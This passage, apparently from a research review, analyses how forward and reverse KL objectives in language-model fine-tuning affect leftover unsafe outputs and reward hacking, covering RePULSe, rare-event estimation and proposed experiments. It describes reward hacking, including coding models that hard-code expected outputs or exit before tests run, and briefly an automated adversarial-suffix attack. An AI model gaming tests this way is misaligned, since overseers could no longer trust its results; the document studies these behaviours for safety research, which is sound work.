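| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 30.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 39.3 | 87.0 |

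Training with forward KL left 38% of the probability on wrong answers, even though the target gave them none. That was ten points more than the setting near reverse KL, which fits the critics' prediction. The model trained with forward KL also solved 11 more of the 200 problems within 256 attempts, as supporters had hoped.

The training signal helps explain the pattern. Before clipping, the pseudo-reward of a correct proof exceeds that of a wrong one by (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α), up to a constant scale. If the policy already gives a correct proof twice its target probability, this advantage is 0.5 under forward KL but 0.997 at α = 0.995, so training at α = 0.995 keeps reinforcing a proof that the policy already overproduces. If a correct proof has a tenth of its target probability, the advantage is 10 under forward KL and 1.01 at α = 0.995. Forward KL therefore concentrates reinforcement on correct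 proofs that the policy underproduces. At α = 0.995, which is close to reverse KL, all correct proofs are reinforced almost equally, and the policy can raise its success rate by repeating the easy ones.

Kruszewski and colleagues also prove an exact formula for the cost of leftover mass. Let c be the total probability that the policy gives to correct answers, and π_c the policy restricted to those answers. For α between 0 and 1, the divergence is

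(1 − c^α) / (α(1 − α)) + c^α·D_α(π_c, p).

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second measures errors in the relative odds of correct ones. If 1% of the probability is on wrong answers, the first term is 0.010 at α = 0, 0.020 at α = 0.5 and 2.0 at α = 0.995. The larger penalty makes wrong answers count far more relative to the second term, but it doesn't make training steps larger, because training drops a constant factor of 1/(1 − α).

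In a small example from the paper, the target gives two valid answers probability 0.5 each and an invalid answer none. One policy gives the valid answers 0.33 each and the invalid one 0.34. Another gives the valid answers 0.8 and 0.1, and the invalid one 0.1. The first policy has a lower forward KL loss (0.42 against 0.57) because it covers both valid answers better, even though it is wrong more than three times as often. At α = 0.5, the second policy has the lower loss.

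Supervised training on the base model's own verified answers minimizes the same forward KL, but with a fixed pool of samples. Removing every bad answer from such a dataset therefore does not guarantee that the trained model will stop giving bad answers.

The direction of the KL alone doesn't determine how much probability remains on bad responses. In the last row of the table, GRPO with a strong KL penalty left 39% of the probability on wrong answers, slightly more than forward KL did, although it nominally fits a reward-tilted target with reverse KL. At the stated coefficient of β = 0.1, that target gives wrong answers less than 0.01% of the probability on a problem that the base model solves half the time. Most of the 39% must therefore come from an incomplete fit or from the limits of the network.

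The forward-KL result is less general because it comes from one base model on one task, and because Kruszewski and colleagues clipped the pseudo-reward. Training at low α was unstable without a limit, but clipping weakens the push towards correct proofs to which the policy gives far too little probability. The paper doesn't establish whether forward KL leaves more wrong answers because its best attainable fit is different or because training takes a different path. They suggest raising α gradually during training to separate these explanations.

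A wrong proof is harmless because the checker rejects it, but harmful text often reaches the user unchecked. According to the paper's ethics statement, weaker adherence to constraints could be more worrying when developers align models with particular policies or behaviors. The two self-distillation experiments described earlier measured safety under both directions of KL, but they used a safer teacher as the target, so neither can show how much harm would remain after fitting a reward-tilted distribution with forward KL.

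### Training on the worst responses

Changing the divergence is an indirect way to remove a rare response that training never samples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, instead look for such responses and train against them. They point out that a model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure rate poses a large risk. On-policy training almost never samples failures that rare.

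Their method, RePULSe, defines a second target made up mostly of bad responses:

p_bad(y) ∝ π(y)·exp(−b·r(y)),

where b > 0 sets how strongly it favors low rewards. It reweights the current policy, not the base model, so it keeps following the failures that the policy still produces. In the four-response example, suppose the policy has reached p* at β = 1 and gives the unsafe response 0.25% of its probability. With b = 5, that response makes up 99.6% of p_bad.

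Sampling from p_bad is as hard as sampling from p*, so RePULSe trains a second language model, the proposal, to approximate p_bad. Each training step draws one set of responses from the policy and one from the proposal. RePULSe uses the policy's responses for an ordinary reinforcement-learning update. It weights the proposal's responses to correct for the proposal's errors, then uses them for a second update that lowers their probability under the policy. A coefficient controls the strength of the second update, and values of 0.1 to 0.2 usually worked best.

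Zhao and colleagues train the proposal with forward KL because they want it to find as many kinds of bad output as possible. Mass-covering training helps remove an unsafe tail here, but only because it is applied to the search for bad responses and not to the deployed policy. The standard likelihood form of forward KL could still collapse, because if all the proposal's samples for a prompt were identical, the loss made that response even more likely. The team instead used a contrastive loss, whose update is zero in that case. On the larger tasks, the contrastive loss gave a better trade-off between reward and bad outputs than the likelihood form.

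The first test was small enough to calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a hand-picked list, mostly of swear words. PPO and RLOO reduced the probability of bad outputs quickly at first, then only slightly. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower probability at nearly the same average reward.

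This experiment also shows that removing bad words does not prevent overoptimization. The runs had no KL penalty, and by the end the policy typically wrote phrases such as "member member" and "contributor contributor", which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to a quirk of the classifier. With a strong KL penalty, the policy wrote phrases that were normal and varied, such as "good man" and "college professor".

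The more realistic tests used two small chat models and 20,000 training prompts, a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests. SmolLM-135M generated up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B generated up to 100. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for the first model or −7 for the second, thresholds the team chose by reading samples. The baselines included PPO, RLOO, RLOO with an extra penalty on low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that used the policy itself as the proposal. Every method had the same total number of samples. Since RePULSe uses half its samples for the proposal, its policy received half as many updates.

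On held-out prompts, RePULSe achieved a lower rate of bad outputs for a given average return (reward minus the KL penalty) with the Llama model. With SmolLM, it did so only in the range where bad outputs were already rare. The paper plots these rates but doesn't tabulate them. Their rough size can be inferred from the cut-offs used in a second measure, the average return on the worst outputs. The team chose the worst 0.01% for SmolLM and the worst 0.3% for Llama because rewards at those cut-offs resembled those of the bad outputs. In an evaluation of 50,000 SmolLM responses, 0.01% is only five, though the averages cover ten training runs.

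Once training is nearly complete, reducing bad outputs lowers average return. The policy p* maximizes J, so a policy that gives bad responses less probability than p* does must have a lower J. The identity behind J shows how small this loss can be. Removing a set of responses with target probability a, while keeping the relative odds of the others, lowers J by −β·log(1 − a). For the unsafe response in the four-response example at β = 1, the loss is 0.0025, compared with a mean proxy reward of 2.09. For an unsafe tail this small, most of the difficulty is in finding the bad responses and lowering their probability without distorting the probabilities of the others. The plots for the real models show larger losses when the coefficient on the second update was too high.

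The team also tested the trained models against an automated attack that searches for a short string of tokens to add to a harmful request. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 responses to the altered prompt was bad. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate for both models. This is encouraging because, in Wolf and colleagues' theory, a prompt can easily amplify a small tail. However, the test used only ten requests, and an attacker could try longer strings.

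In both realistic settings, the reward model that trained the policy was also used to determine which outputs were bad. If it doesn't score a harmful response as bad, RePULSe doesn't specifically target that response, and the evaluation doesn't count it. In the four-response example, if the reward model scores the unsafe response at 0, the same as the plain answer, p_bad keeps the policy's odds between the two, and the second update pushes both down. An exploit with a reward of 6 has almost no probability under p_bad. RePULSe can therefore shrink a tail of responses that the reward model scores as bad, but it doesn't directly protect against reward hacking.

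RePULSe's advantage also depended on how long the other methods trained. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, RePULSe could still beat baselines that had made the same number of passes over the prompts, but it fell far behind baselines that had made twice as many. Zhao and colleagues expect it to overtake them with enough computation but lacked the resources to check. They also warn that a base model with few bad outputs may give the proposal model too little to learn from, and that a capable proposal model would itself be harmful if someone stole or released it.

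## Measurements that would tell the effects apart

RePULSe could do better or worse than the same baselines depending on how long they had been trained. Comparisons of forward and reverse KL have the same problem, because training length, among other things, affects how often a policy produces exploits or unsafe responses.

### Four explanations for the same result

Two policies may differ because their targets use a different β or reward model. *GARDO* (2025) traces reward hacking in image generators to the target, since a proxy reward that ranks images wrongly distorts the optimum itself.

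The choice of divergence can also make a difference, mainly when the network cannot represent p*. *DRIFT* (2026) notes that forward and reverse KL have the same curvature at p*, so the two should give similar results when the fit is nearly exact.

Exposure to samples is another possible cause, since a policy that never sampled an exploit during training had no chance to learn it.

The last explanation is that one policy has moved less from the base model. In the four-response example, suppose training at β = 1 stops when every log-odds has made half of its intended change. The policy then equals the target for β = 2. It gives the unsafe response 1.5% of the time instead of 0.25%, and the exploit 1.3% of the time instead of 12%. Stopping early is therefore enough to make a policy seem to resist reward hacking and preserve a harmful tail, the two effects people attribute to mass-covering objectives.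 A reverse-KL run that stopped at this point would show both effects too.

### Comparing a policy with its own target

To separate the target from the fit, choose a set S of responses, such as planted exploits or known unsafe answers, and compute the ratio π(S)/p*(S). Sampling from the trained policy gives the numerator. For the denominator, draw responses y_1, …, y_n from the base model and weight each one by its exponentiated reward:

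p*(S) ≈ Σ_{y_i in S} exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ_i exp(r(y_i)/β).

The same draws serve for every β and every set S.

Suppose 10,000 draws from the four-response base model contain 3,000 helpful answers, 6,390 plain ones, 600 unsafe ones and 10 exploits. At β = 1, the total weights of these groups are 22,167, 6,390, 81 and 4,034, which sum to 32,672. The estimate of p* is 81/32,672, or 0.25%, for the unsafe responses and 4,034/32,672, or 12.3%, for the exploits. The table compares these estimates with a hypothetical trained policy.

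| Set | Base model | Target | Trained policy | Ratio of policy to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 6% | 0.25% | 1% | 4.0 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 12.3% | 13% | 1.05 |

The exploits come from the target, so a different divergence would not remove them, but a better reward model or a larger β might. The unsafe responses are four times as common as they would be under the target, so the fit added or kept three quarters of them, which better training could remove.

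A policy with a ratio near one can still be harmful, because p* keeps any harm that the reward model misses. A ratio below one for an exploit may mean only that the policy has failed to reach its target, not that it resists reward hacking. If the target gives S no probability, as in the theorem-proving experiment, the ratio is infinite and the excess mass, π(S) − p*(S), is the better measure. Each prompt has its own p*, so evaluators should compare π with p* on each prompt before averaging.

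A high ratio shows that the fit is poor but not why. In the earlier example, where the network had to keep the base model's odds of helpful to unsafe answers, the unsafe response has a ratio of 46 under forward KL and 38 under reverse KL. Most of each ratio comes from this constraint, and the choice of divergence explains only the difference between 46 and 38.

A second comparison tests for weaker optimization. Find the β′ at which the reward-tilted distribution is as far from the base model as the trained policy is, then divide π(S) by that distribution's share of S. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that the same base-model draws give the distance needed to find β′, because

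KL(p*‖π_ref) = E_{p*}[r]/β − log Z.

The policy that stopped halfway and the target for β = 2 are both 0.17 nats from the base model, so both of the policy's matched ratios equal one. For the network with the fixed odds, both ratios stay above 35 after matching, so weaker optimization cannot explain them.

### When a few draws dominate the estimate

The weighted estimate becomes unreliable at small β because a few draws carry most of the total weight. A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each draw. In the four-response example, 10,000 base-model draws have an effective sample size of about 590 at β = 1 and 12 at β = 0.5.

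The effective sample size does not reveal when a set of 1,000 draws has missed the exploit. At β = 0.5, such a set has an effective sample size of about 320, which looks adequate. But its estimate of Z is 17 instead of 180, so it overstates the target's share of every other response about tenfold. A policy with ten times too much unsafe mass would appear to match its target.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) offer a better check in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The logarithm of the usual estimate of Z is too low on average, but replacing one of the draws with an exact sample from the target makes it too high on average. A wide gap between the two estimates is a sign that the ordinary draws have missed something important. In the example at β = 0.5, an exact target sample is an exploit 91% of the time, and combining one exploit with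 999 draws that contain none raises the estimate of log Z from 2.8 to 5.2, which is about right.

Exact samples can take a lot of compute. In one of the paper's tasks, rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one toxic story from a 33-million-parameter model. Ordinary importance sampling from the base model generally produced none. The paper's method builds many stories in parallel, one token at a time. It uses a learned function to predict which unfinished stories will turn out toxic, then copies those and drops others. When this function also guided the choice of each token, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer samples.

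### What each explanation predicts

The next table lists what each explanation predicts for the ratio π(S)/p*(S), and for the gap between two policies, when one condition changes.

| Explanation | Smaller β | Other divergence, same β | Larger network | More or fresher samples | Equal KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | π(S) changes, ratio stays near 1 | No change | No change | No change | Ratio stays near 1 |
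| Divergence | Unsafe ratio rises | Ratio changes | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Exposure | Exploit ratio falls further below 1 | No change if both use the same samples | Little change | Ratio approaches 1 | Gap may remain |
| Less optimization | Ratio moves further from 1 | Ratio changes if one loss trains faster | No clear prediction | Little change for the same number of updates | Gap mostly disappears |

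The β column follows from earlier examples. For the network with fixed odds, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the unsafe ratio under forward KL from 46 to about 2,500, because the target's share shrinks much faster than the policy's. For a policy trained on groups of 8 base-model draws, the same change lowers the exploit ratio from 0.07 to 0.009.

The last column is less clear-cut than the others because forward and reverse KL can take different paths to the same target. Forward KL's first steps favor the exploit far more strongly than reverse KL's, so two unfinished runs may differ even at the same distance from the base model. If further training closes the gap, the training path caused it rather than the final fit.

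Several explanations can hold at once, so a single comparison will rarely settle the matter.

### An experiment that isolates the divergence

A direct test needs a reward with a known error. A reward model can serve as the true reward, and the proxy can be the same model plus a bonus for a particular closing phrase that the base model uses in about one in a thousand responses. The bonus and β should be set so that the phrase has a moderate probability under p*, such as 10%, so a policy could use it either less or more often than p* does.

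The test also needs a labelled set of unsafe responses, covering some kinds of harm that the proxy scores low and others that it scores like ordinary answers. Forward and reverse KL should differ much more on the low-scoring kinds, where the target distribution puts very little probability.

Both divergences must then fit one target using the same samples. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) provides a suitable construction. For a group of K responses, it defines the target weights

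w_k = P_k·exp(R_k/τ) / Σ_j P_j·exp(R_j/τ),

where R_k is the reward, τ is the temperature and P_k is the response's share of the group's probability at the current training step. The paper shows that the identity behind J also holds within a group, with w as the target. Replacing P with the base model's shares makes w the part of p* that lies within the group. One run can then minimize KL(w‖π) and another KL(π‖w), with π rescaled to the same group. Neither loss directly controls responses outside the group, so the final measurements need fresh samples from each policy.

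Repeating both runs with groups drawn from the current policy would separate the effect of the divergence from the effect of the sample source. With three values of β, three network sizes and five random seeds, the full design takes 180 runs, which is practical only for small models. A first version could be even smaller. In the two-token experiment with RePULSe, Zhao and colleagues calculated the total probability of bad outputs exactly with about 50,000 model evaluations. With one-token responses, scoring the whole vocabulary would also give p* exactly.

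The final comparison should be made twice, once at equal proxy reward and once at equal KL from the base model. Two policies will rarely match on both, because p* has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, and a policy that fits p* less closely has less reward at the same KL.

The direction of this second KL matters too, because KL(π_ref‖π) barely depends on how rare an exploit was in the base model. In a simulation in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a distant new mode with 5% of the policy's probability added about 0.05 nats to KL(π_ref‖π) but 0.6 to 0.7 nats to KL(π‖π_ref). Matching policies on KL(π_ref‖π) could therefore pair one that has a new exploit with one that does not.

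### Existing studies that come close

Some studies deliberately add errors to a reward, but none of those below also compares the two divergences on a fixed target. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a toy problem small enough to calculate exactly, with two faulty proxies. One proxy overrates rare, poor outputs. As optimization against that proxy strengthened, the mean true reward of the regularized optimum rose from 0.31 to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40. For a restricted family of policies that could shift probability only along one feature and within limits, the mean true reward ended at 0.60.

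The other proxy overrates an output that is already common. With it, the restricted family reached a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of only 0.04. Limits that protect against a rare exploit can therefore fail against a common one, so the proposed experiment should plant both kinds.

Khalaf and colleagues also controlled where the proxy was wrong in their synthetic experiment, but they selected among existing responses instead of training a policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained policies and compared its method with five baselines, using the same proxy for every algorithm and a separate model as the true reward. It repeated the comparison with proxies of three sizes. Most baselines overoptimized, while the new method reached the highest true reward. However, the methods had different objectives, and one baseline was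 PPO without a KL penalty, so the targets differed too.

Studies of coding models offer useful controls. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the prompt hinted at both tricks. A correct solution would fail an incorrect test, so passing is a sign of an exploit, which makes exploits easy to label. The control runs used the same environment with the loopholes closed.

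*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used the same 200 training steps and optimizer settings for every method in its comparison. It also used two models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards became routine, because earlier training of that kind could mask or alter the hacking. Policies trained for the same number of steps can still end up at different distances from the base model, so they would need to be matched on that distance afterwards.

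Other studies compare the divergences without a planted error. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compared forward and reverse KL to the same reference distribution and found that forward KL performed significantly better. The paper derives that reference from the current policy, so the target changes during training, and it measures success by task performance.

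In their paper on twisted sequential Monte Carlo, Zhao and colleagues trained models with PPO, which minimizes reverse KL, and DPG, which minimizes forward KL, on the same targets and measured both divergences.

| Task | PPO, reverse KL | PPO, forward KL | DPG, reverse KL | DPG, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
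| Filling in missing text | 19.37 | 14.07 | 13.27 | 4.90 |

On toxic stories, each method did better on the divergence it minimized. On the other two tasks, DPG came closer to the target by both measures, although PPO's results on the reviews varied widely. For the missing-text task, the paper attributes DPG's lead to its use of exact target samples, while PPO learned only from its own samples. That is an effect of exposure to different samples, but a reader who saw only the training losses could easily have attributed it to the divergence.

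### Counting rare responses

The ratio needs an estimate of π(S), which is hard to get when S is rare. If none of n independent responses is unsafe, the true rate is probably below 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce no unsafe responses only about 5% of the time. Finding none in 1,000 responses therefore cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, which is higher than the probability p* assigns to the unsafe response at β = 1.

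When events do occur, the relative error of the estimated rate is about one over the square root of their number. Reducing the error to 30% takes about 11 events, so a rate of 10⁻⁴ needs about 110,000 samples. To compare two policies, a team would need about 235,000 samples from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ at the 5% significance level.

The labels must also be very accurate. If one response in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, false alarms outnumber harmful responses ten to one. People or a stronger model would have to check the flagged responses.

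Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. It draws responses from a proposal model q that favors S, then averages π(y)/q(y) over all draws, counting zero for responses outside S. If q lands in S half the time and preserves the policy's relative probabilities within S, 11 draws give the same 30% error as 110,000 draws from the policy itself. Real proposals are much less accurate. If q never produces some kinds of unsafe response, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample will contain no sign of the problem.

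### How accurate the estimation methods are

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested such methods against known answers, using transformers with one, two and four layers that always output their most likely token. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would produce a particular token. The true probabilities, measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs.

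Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activations or outputs. The more sophisticated of the latter two, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, but it assumes the parts are independent.

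Importance sampling tended to do best, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. The comparison used a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. Many methods often estimated a probability of zero, which makes this loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities.

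Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those probabilities for a deployed model. They designed a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, while QLD tended to overestimate.

Their own estimator splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A probability of 10⁻⁶, for example, is the product of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that have come closest to triggering the token, copies them and varies the copies slightly. When the loss treated over- and underestimates about equally, this method beat QLD on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When the loss punished underestimates heavily,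 QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate.

That bias may be acceptable in a safety audit, but it could distort a test of excess mass. Overestimating π(S) by a factor of four would make a perfect fit look like the unsafe row in the earlier table. These experiments also concern single tokens from tiny models, so they provide little evidence of how well the methods would measure a broad class of harmful answers.

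In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with much larger models and predicted how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment would be. For each prompt in a small test set, they measured the probability p of a bad response. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest values, plotting −log(−log p) against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. The line implies that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If the worst of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the forecast p is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

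The forecasting method was tested on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among up to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method. When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

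Estimates with errors of this size can alert a developer to a danger that a short test missed, but they are too imprecise for comparing two divergences whose unsafe rates differ by a factor of two or three. The experiments also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, whereas Jones and colleagues caution that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.
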